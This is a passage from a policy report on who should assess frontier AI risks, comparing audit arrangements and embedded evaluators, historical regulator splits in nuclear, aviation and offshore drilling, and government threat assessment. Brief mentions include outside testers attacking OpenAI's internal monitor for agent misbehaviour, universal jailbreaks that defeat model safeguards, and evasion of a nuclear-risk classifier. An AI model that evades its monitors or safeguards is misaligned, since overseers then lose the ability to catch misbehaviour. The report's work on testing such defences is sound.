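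The RAND ranking is useful evidence of what a group of informed Americans expected in early 2025. It can't show how much harm an audit would prevent, because nobody tested one and measured the result, whereas Duflo and colleagues did so in Gujarat. Another 24 experts might have ranked the measures differently, and agreement after three rounds can come from conformity as well as from better arguments. Judgements of feasibility also go out of date quickly. About 16 months later, a leading developer was asking for mandatory government tests. Finally, the panel judged mandatory audits, which differ from risk assessments done by a public body itself.

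Romanosky and colleagues say that structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours could help even if Congress doesn't pass a comprehensive law. Safe harbours protect researchers from punishment for investigating and reporting flaws.

### Three ways to organise private assessors

OpenAI's proposal included a licensed private market, in which CAISI would certify assessors and large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year. Khan compares this with FedRAMP, the American programme for approving cloud services, in which accredited private firms do the assessments. Certification could keep out incompetent auditors, but those that remained would still want the developer to hire them again. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone else select them. She also notes that the annual audit would check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not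 whether its public report left something out.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. This would take the choice and payment of auditors away from the developer, as the Gujarat experiment did. But the fee is opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. Because the federal government would create it, the clearinghouse would also be open to some of the political pressure that its proponents fear in agencies. Still, influencing several audit firms through their accreditation would take a president longer than calling the head of a government laboratory.

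*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something like a levy. Each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels of the time. The top of that range is five times CAISI's annual budget. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those who worked with a single company. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

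The contributions would rise automatically with spending on AI, an advantage over an annual grant. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund and bring in its founding members. Unless a law required payment, a company unhappy with the assessors could threaten to stop contributing.

### What has come of the embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI chose another route in September 2026, when they promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic has since done more to keep the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six team members have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal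 systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should do this job. Accenture's position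 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, which call for evaluators that don't depend financially or operationally on the company they examine (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Clubic).

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, though developers give it access and free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey the company had relied on. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access five months later. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access, but it is only one case.

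The same organisation had less freedom at OpenAI. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. An evaluator's independence can thus change with the contract, even if its staff and funding stay the same.

OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on 16 November, on the narrower terms described in the previous section. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen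 its relationships with them.

The terms also limit what the assessors can report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's rule that it cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's primary task.

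Even so, outside testers working inside OpenAI have already found several new vulnerabilities in the system it uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. In October, METR reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked that system. A government tester with access only to the finished model could not have run this exercise.

### The accord's external auditor

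In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support this commitment, so a company may be able to claim compliance without using a separate audit firm.

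The pledge became more specific on 3 December, when the administration met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies promised to set up in-house teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor their models' safety. They also aim to have an independent board committee at each company review compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that hires its own auditor and reviews its own compliance gets more outside scrutiny than before, but it still controls the auditor's contract, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

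| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | Who chooses it | Can a developer stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Taxpayers | The government | Yes |
| Licensed auditor, under OpenAI's proposal | Developer | Developer, from certified firms | Not a large frontier developer |
| Clearinghouse | Industry, through an opt-in fee | Clearinghouse | Yes |
| Common fund | Developers, through the fund | Fund | Yes, unless a law compels payment |
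| Embedded evaluator | Varies: Anthropic pays Accenture, METR takes no fee | Developer | Yes |
| Accord's external auditor | Developer | Developer | Yes |

### Secrets and lawsuits

Private assessors can see a company's secrets if their contract allows it, but they need security clearances to see the state's. A government assessor can use classified intelligence more easily, but it may still have to ask the company for other information. Either would need information from both the company and the state to fully assess a weapons risk.

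The choice of assessor also affects whom victims could sue. They could try to sue the developer whoever did the assessment, and perhaps also a negligent private assessor. American law bars most claims over federal officials' discretionary judgements, so victims would have little chance of successfully suing a government assessor that wrongly cleared a model. That protection makes it easier for officials to report frankly, but it also removes one penalty for carelessness.

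Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested safe harbours to encourage disclosure, because a developer, evaluator or government body that reveals a danger before anyone has a fix may face legal trouble. Protecting a developer because it passed an audit would be riskier, since it would give the company another reason to look for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's proposal rejects "blanket safe harbors", but Khan notes that the proposal leaves open whether compliance would protect a company in court or merely count as evidence of care.

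### Why five developers may not need a market

Khan's main argument for a government assessor is that private assessors would have so little work. FedRAMP relies on private assessors because the government can't handle the volume of assessments itself. But there are only about five frontier developers, so she thinks a government team might be quicker to set up than a new profession with its own standards, accreditation and funding. The team would not depend on fees from the companies it assessed, and it would work close to the classified information that some tests require.

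The small number of customers strengthens her point about independence. A private firm that offended one of five developers could lose a fifth of its potential market, and the other four would probably hear about it. A government team doesn't depend on developers for repeat business, although it still needs their cooperation.

Her claim about speed is less certain, because the government would still have to recruit scarce experts, arrange clearances and provide secure computers. CAISI in late 2026, with its small budget and informal ties to the White House, is also far from the body she describes. If the government funded both a public assessor and a private market, they would compete for the same staff. The government could instead contract some of the work to an FFRDC, a research non-profit that works for it long-term and accepts little outside business.

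Khan accepts that the volume of work could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, and she thinks a mix of public and private assessors is reasonable. But she objects to treating the private market as the default when nobody has yet explained why five companies need one.

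## What happened when other industries separated safety assessment from industry?

The American safety agencies for nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling all had close ties to the companies they oversaw, and the government eventually loosened those ties. The nuclear and offshore drilling agencies had a conflict of interest because they also had a duty to help their industries grow. The aviation agency had handed part of its work to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

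### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to build up a civilian nuclear industry and also decide whether the industry's reactors were safe. This mandate created a conflict of interest, because every doubt about a reactor's safety made it harder to build up the industry. In hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from laboratories that worked for the AEC testified that they doubted its standards for emergency cooling systems. Critics accused the AEC of having discouraged such doubts.

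President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts how two agencies replaced the AEC the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research and development. About 1,970 of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC, while 6,320 employees went to ERDA. Safety was only one motive for the change. The Senate's Committee on Government Operations wanted to bring scattered energy research together and, "at the same time, upgrade the regulation" of nuclear power.

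On its own blog, the NRC credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry" (NRC 2014). But the agency is not a neutral judge, and its early record was poor. In March 1979, four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It also found that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices, which is not very surprising, since most of the NRC's regulators had come from the AEC.

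American reactors became more reliable over the following two decades, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the 1974 split, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share lessons. There is slightly better evidence that the split made the regulator more candid. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary of the Reactor Safety Study, an estimate of accident risks that the AEC had commissioned. That would have been harder for an agency that still had to promote reactors.

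### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft designs. Congress removed most of the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, so its mandate was no longer the main problem. But Congress also required the FAA to run a programme that delegated some certification work to manufacturers. Boeing paid and managed the employees, known as authorized representatives, who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf.

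Two new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a program called MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) announced the results of the committee's inquiry. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, but they drew on five hearings, about 600,000 pages of documents, interviews and information from whistleblowers (Fortune, 2020).

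The inquiry found several points at which information about the aircraft failed to reach the FAA or failed to change its decisions:

- Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. The committee's preliminary findings, which Good Morning America reported, described this as a way to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.
- In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler, and the design did not change enough.
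- One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, when federal guidelines assume four. The law did not oblige Boeing to tell the FAA, though the committee called its silence "inexcusable".
- FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", as Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the report.

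The first three findings show what can go wrong when a company's employees do the regulator's work. They know more than outsiders would, but what they know may stay inside the company. The fourth finding is about the FAA's own managers, who set aside independent conclusions reached by the government experts under them. Taking work back from Boeing would not have fixed that problem.

The FAA defended its certification processes, saying they had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs" (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). This claim has some support, because American passenger airlines had had hardly any fatal accidents in the preceding decade. But the committee replied, in effect, that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules and was still unsafe (Good Morning America).

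In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, the FAA must approve the people who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with them can face fines. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings about critical design features.

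The Act also required outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 they reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, giving managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that managers could still do so, particularly through pay and furlough rankings. This is fairly direct evidence that the reforms, or Boeing's response to the scandal, made it less risky for employees to speak candidly. It doesn't show that aircraft became safer. The MAX flew again because Boeing had redesigned MCAS. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, but that was a manufacturing fault rather than a design fault, so it is little evidence for or against the new certification rules.

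### The break-up of the Minerals Management Service

Until 2010 the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama appointed, blamed mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean for the blowout. It also found that the demand for lease revenue and industry's pressure for quick permits had led the agency to put production ahead of safety.

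For example, the commission reported that MMS had tried under several administrations to make companies adopt documented safety management systems, but industry opposed the rule, and MMS did not impose it until after the spill. MMS also dropped a plan to collect more data on accidents when the White House budget office agreed with companies' complaints about the cost. Besides the conflict in its mandate, MMS had too little money and technical expertise. Its budget had stayed flat or shrunk over twenty years while deepwater production boomed.

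The staff had a reputation for corruption too. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) describes a 2008 inspector general's report about employees who accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients and had sex with employees of energy companies. But this scandal had less to do with the spill than people often suppose. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, a study of the reorganisation, points out that the report mainly concerned about 50 people in the revenue division in Colorado, far from the offshore inspectors. The commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses had played a role in the blowout, according to a passage reproduced by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy.

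By October 2011 the Interior Department had replaced MMS with three bodies. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety, and a separate office collected the revenue. The National Commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, led by a technically qualified director appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for a term of five or six years. It warned that the department's plan did not fully insulate safety from the pressure to produce.

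Carrigan argues that the break-up was largely symbolic. The revenue staff already worked separately, so the department mostly just renamed them. BOEM and BSEE kept the same computer system and the same New Orleans office, and a taskforce identified 49 points where they depended on each other. One official reassured investigators that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle matters with colleagues in the other bureau.

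Years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found serious weaknesses at BSEE. *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) concluded that BSEE had still not fixed deficiencies in its investigations, environmental compliance work and enforcement that inquiries had identified after the spill. The next year, GAO blamed the slow progress of several safety initiatives largely on poor coordination and weak commitment from BSEE's leaders. About ten years after the split, GAO judged that BSEE had met all the criteria for restructuring its oversight, after a programme of more than 180 actions (10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*). But in 2024 GAO found that BSEE was not effectively enforcing deadlines for plugging old wells and removing old platforms. More than 75% of the Gulf infrastructure due for removal was past its deadline,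 the Oil & Gas Journal (2024) reported.

The United States had no comparable spill during the nearly fifteen years when the two bureaus were separate, but this is only weak evidence that separating them reduced the risk. Suppose the old system carried a 4% chance of a major disaster each year, and an effective reform would have cut that to 2%. The chance of fifteen years without a disaster would be about 74% if the reform worked and 54% if it did nothing. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should end up only about 58% confident that the reform worked.

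Even that small gain could not be credited to the split alone, because the government also halted deepwater drilling for months, tightened the rules on well design and blowout prevention, and asked Congress for $91 million more to oversee offshore drilling. Companies also built equipment to contain a blown-out well. Carrigan also shows that a quiet period can be misleading. From 1975 to 2009, American offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels, less than a fortieth of what the Deepwater Horizon well released in three months. In the fourteen years before the disaster, Congress had held only one hearing that substantially discussed offshore regulation.

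The separation ended in July 2026, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Interior Department, in *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, attributes the change to more than a decade of experience and promises better coordination and less duplication. Democratic lawmakers asked for an investigation. The new agency soon proposed to loosen several safety rules for Arctic drilling (gCaptain, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). Its acting director then left (Patteson 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*) for Halliburton, which had supplied the cement for the well that blew out in 2010.

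The same caution applies to these events. The Arctic proposal carried out a presidential order that predated the merger, and a separate BSEE would probably have received the same instruction. But the events do show how easily one interior secretary could undo what another had set up by order. The National Commission had asked Congress to write the new structure into law to make it permanent.

### Regulators that live on industry fees

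The National Commission wanted oil companies to pay for the agencies that regulated them. Its model was the Federal Communications Commission, which runs almost entirely on compulsory fees from telecommunications companies. A company that dislikes its regulator cannot stop paying or hire a different one. These fees therefore differ from the direct payments in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors became more honest once factories no longer paid them directly.

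The offshore industry already paid the Minerals Management Service (MMS) about $10 million a year in inspection fees, but these covered only about 3% of the agency's budget. MMS had deferred to industry even though it was almost entirely publicly funded. Its problems were that Congress gave it too little money and that the industry could lobby both Congress and the White House. A fixed fee could have given it a steadier income.

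The NRC has recovered most of its budget from the companies it licenses since the early 1990s, and its handling of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio gives evidence both for and against the idea that such funding makes a regulator lenient. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted the plant to shut by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks. The agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. But the NRC then kept the plant closed for about two years, and in 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then.

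A regulator whose income depended on the owner's goodwill probably would not have done that. The case also shows that a separate regulator can be too lenient without any bribe or threat, because its staff come to see a company's costs as their own problem. Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen this way even when the law is clear about who works for whom.

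### Delay and lost expertise

A body whose only job is safety is blamed for accidents but gets little credit when a useful product arrives on time, so it may be too cautious. Critics have long accused the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of this. According to Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, many observers regard the end of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a major turning point for nuclear power. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump blamed the NRC for the small number of reactors built since 1978 and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new ones.

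The nuclear industry declined after the 1974 split, but the timing does not prove that the split was the cause. Utilities cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive, and the accident at Three Mile Island would have led any regulator to require more of them. It is similarly hard to separate the split's effect on reactor safety from the effects of other changes.

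The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, told AP that two agencies with overlapping duties could cause inconsistencies and delays. The association had an interest in faster permits, but an earlier split had drawn similar complaints. The government created MMS in 1982 because offshore work had been divided between two agencies. Carrigan quotes a congressional committee's view that this division had often caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". An independent panel also found that poor revenue collection was costing taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

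Separation can also cut a regulator off from expertise. MMS's geologists studied oil reservoirs mainly to help with leasing, but the safety staff used their work too. The 49 connections between BOEM and BSEE may have made the two agencies less independent of each other, but cutting them could have left inspectors knowing less about the wells. The NRC faced a similar problem when most of the AEC's research went to ERDA. Congress gave the NRC its own research office, but the NRC has continued to buy much of its research from the Energy Department's national laboratories. The FAA kept relying on Boeing's engineers because it could not easily replace them.

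### How AI differs

All three industries had some record of accidents and near misses. The National Commission counted 79 occasions between 1996 and 2009 when Gulf operators lost control of a well. An assessor can learn from such events which safeguards tend to fail, even if none becomes a catastrophe. AI has had a few incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but there is no comparable record of attempts to build a weapon with a model's help. The offshore case suggests starting to collect incident reports early, before companies have a settled practice to defend.

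AI also changes much faster than the technology in these industries. Airlines fly an aircraft design for decades, and the NRC can license a reactor for forty years. BSEE needed about ten years to correct its main organisational faults, and in that time AI developers would release many generations of models. This makes the loss of expertise more serious than in the older industries. An engineer who leaves Boeing for the FAA still understands aircraft five years later, but much of what a tester knows about an AI developer's systems may be out of date within a year of leaving. Strict rules against moving between developers and the assessor could therefore prevent divided loyalties but leave the assessor badly informed.

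Finally, much of the knowledge needed to judge AI risks is classified. An NRC engineer can assess most reactor accidents without knowing how to design a bomb, so Congress could leave the weapons programme with ERDA when it split the AEC. A civilian AI assessor needs help with nuclear risks from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which now runs that programme, and help with foreign hackers from the National Security Agency. Separating the assessor from every agency with its own interest in AI could therefore cut it off from the people who understand these threats.

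## What can governments assess that developers cannot?

A developer can measure its model's knowledge of weapons, but it usually can't find out who wants such weapons, how close they are to getting them, or whether a warhead design that the model produces would work. Governments have some of these answers and keep most of them secret. But developers know things about their models that no government could learn by testing the finished product.

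### From the attacker to the threshold

Analysts start a threat assessment by listing who might want to cause mass harm and what each of them can already do. A state with a weapons programme may need no help from a chatbot, and a lone extremist may fail even with that help, so a model could make the most difference to groups in between. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was such a group, with money, laboratories and trained scientists.

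The analysts then break an attack into steps and look for the hard ones. To spread a disease, a group has to get a dangerous strain, grow it, keep it alive and release it in a form that infects people. In 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo and harmed nobody, because it had grown a strain used in vaccines. An analyst who knew only that the cult employed biologists would have overestimated its ability to carry out an attack.

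They then ask which of the hard steps a model would make easier, and by how much. If every step has to succeed, the chance of the whole attack succeeding is the product of the chances at each step. Raising one step's chance of success from 90% to 100% makes the attack only about 11% more likely to succeed, but raising it from 5% to 50% makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed. The attacker also has to get past the developer's safeguards to obtain that help. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that make a model answer most questions in a field accurately and in detail despite its safeguards.

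The analysts also estimate how many people a successful attack would kill. Unlike a toxin, a contagious pathogen can spread beyond the people first exposed to it. Finally, someone has to set a threshold for treating a model differently. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also burdens more harmless ones. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people carry out a real attack, so any threshold includes a guess about how test scores relate to danger.

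Anthropic's public *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

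Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.22. It also scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Anthropic says it's hard to be fully confident that a model crosses the lower of its two capability thresholds, so it applies the matching safeguards anyway. It concluded that Opus 5 does not cross the higher one. Both thresholds describe what a model could do for a hypothetical user, and the test scores don't measure how many such people exist or whether any of them are trying to cause harm.

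### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts usually break the risk of an attack into three factors:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Multiplying them gives the expected harm. A capability test mainly informs estimates of vulnerability, because it measures how much a model would raise an attempt's chance of success.

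The formula works better for floods than for attacks, because attackers look for weak points. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some group makes a serious attempt at mass murder. Judging by past cases, analysts expect nine in ten attempts to use chemicals, with a 20% chance of success and 50 deaths per success. They expect the rest to use a pathogen, with a 1% chance of success and 10,000 deaths per success. Then a new AI model raises the chance of success with a pathogen to 5%.

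| | Attempts that use a pathogen | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 10% | 1.9 |
| With the model, if attackers choose as before | 10% | 5.9 |
| With the model, if more attackers switch to pathogens | 50% | 25.5 |

With these invented numbers, an assessor could measure the model's help perfectly and still underestimate the risk more than fourfold by assuming that attackers would behave as they had before. Defences also change what attackers do. If developers block questions about pathogens, a group might go back to chemicals, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

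Threat is the hardest factor to estimate because it depends on what attackers believe about the other two, attackers hide their plans, and there have been too few serious attempts for past frequency to be a good guide. It is also the factor developers know least about.

### Knowledge that developers can't have

Intelligence agencies intercept messages, recruit informants and capture documents. They can rarely share the details with a company, because a leak could expose the source. A developer might notice that a user keeps asking about toxins, while an agency might know that the same person has just bought laboratory equipment under a false name.

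Agencies can also get the threat badly wrong. In 2005 a presidential commission reported that American intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-invasion judgments about Iraq's weapons programmes. It also found that al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme had been further along than analysts thought before American forces entered Afghanistan in 2001. Official estimates of the threat therefore deserve some scepticism, even if developers could not produce better ones.

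The NSA knows a good deal about which tools and software flaws foreign hackers already use, which helps it judge how much a model would add to what attackers can already do. A model that can break into a certain kind of network would be of little help to a foreign intelligence service that can already do so, but it could help a criminal gang a great deal.

American law goes furthest in keeping nuclear knowledge from developers. The Atomic Energy Act automatically classifies information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it, even when a private person works it out from public sources. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after another publication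 printed similar material, so the courts never settled how far the law reaches.

If a developer's model produces a plausible bomb design, the company can't simply ask an official whether the design is right, because the official would disclose secret information by confirming it and even more by correcting it.

Knowing how to design a nuclear bomb isn't enough to build one. In the 1960s, a few young physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, who had no access to weapons secrets, produced a credible design from public information in about three years, but they didn't have to obtain the plutonium. An assessor of nuclear risk therefore has to know both whether an AI model's physics is correct and who might obtain weapons material, and governments know much more than developers about both.

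The government's advantage is smaller in biology, because scientists publish most research on pathogens. Anthropic's virology tests came partly from SecureBio and other private organisations, which could write useful questions without access to state secrets.

### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

In April 2024 the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, began testing whether Anthropic's models would help people make nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA's specialists tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment. It did not disclose the findings.

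The NNSA and Anthropic later found a way to use the secret work in a public product. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. The staff did not need to be told why a given question was dangerous, and they used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

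Testing the classifier was also difficult, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

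In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in its test and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8% of all prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were therefore harmful, whereas harmful prompts are very rare in real use.

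A perfect record on harmless prompts is therefore only limited evidence that a classifier rarely raises false alarms. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would have about a 20% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, but it would raise about 20,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of its real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers were using deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

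The test was also weak evidence about dangers that the NNSA left off its list. The list shaped the classifier, and the NNSA's examples shaped the test, so both could have the same gaps. The NNSA may also have had to leave out some of its most useful indicators because they were too secret to share.

Still, neither side could easily have built the system alone. Anthropic would have had to guess which questions would worry a weapons designer, and the NNSA had no access to the conversations. The NNSA contributed knowledge that Anthropic lacked, but the collaboration is a poor example of independent assessment because Anthropic supplied the models, built the classifier and announced the results.

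Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But its relations with the government broke down early in 2026, when it refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. An NNSA spokesperson's statement left open whether the nuclear tests would continue. The system card for Opus 5, published that July, has no section on nuclear weapons, but this doesn't show that the tests had stopped, because Anthropic had kept earlier findings private.

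The NNSA has other difficulties keeping up with AI. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reported that the agency had authorised its first cloud system for secret and restricted data, to support a scientific research programme. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, said that the government could no longer set the pace in computing, as it had when bomb simulations drove the market, and could not keep up if buying equipment took five to seven years.

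### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 makes secret knowledge central to cyber assessment. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to create a benchmark and a voluntary framework. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of Defense through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the offices they must consult.

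The benchmark is classified and covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies must determine the threshold for this status, and the White House's order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, this phrase refers to the threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the director's power as including the final decision on each model, and criticises combining the two roles. The director must consult CISA and White House officials but doesn't need their agreement.

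Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against cyber-attacks.

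The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer that offered the government a week would still be taking part. The period also ends with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release.

Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a secret threshold, and that the public won't get the usual chance to comment on the standard. It also expects some foreign developers to hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency. A policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the choice of partners could let the government punish companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

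An early draft would reportedly have made the review compulsory, but the section's last clause rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. That clause limits only what section 3 authorises, not the government's other legal powers. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the government used one of those powers, an export-control order, within the following two months to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. A company deciding whether to volunteer might therefore cooperate to avoid similar treatment, or it might worry about what the government would do with an alarming result.

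### What was in place after August

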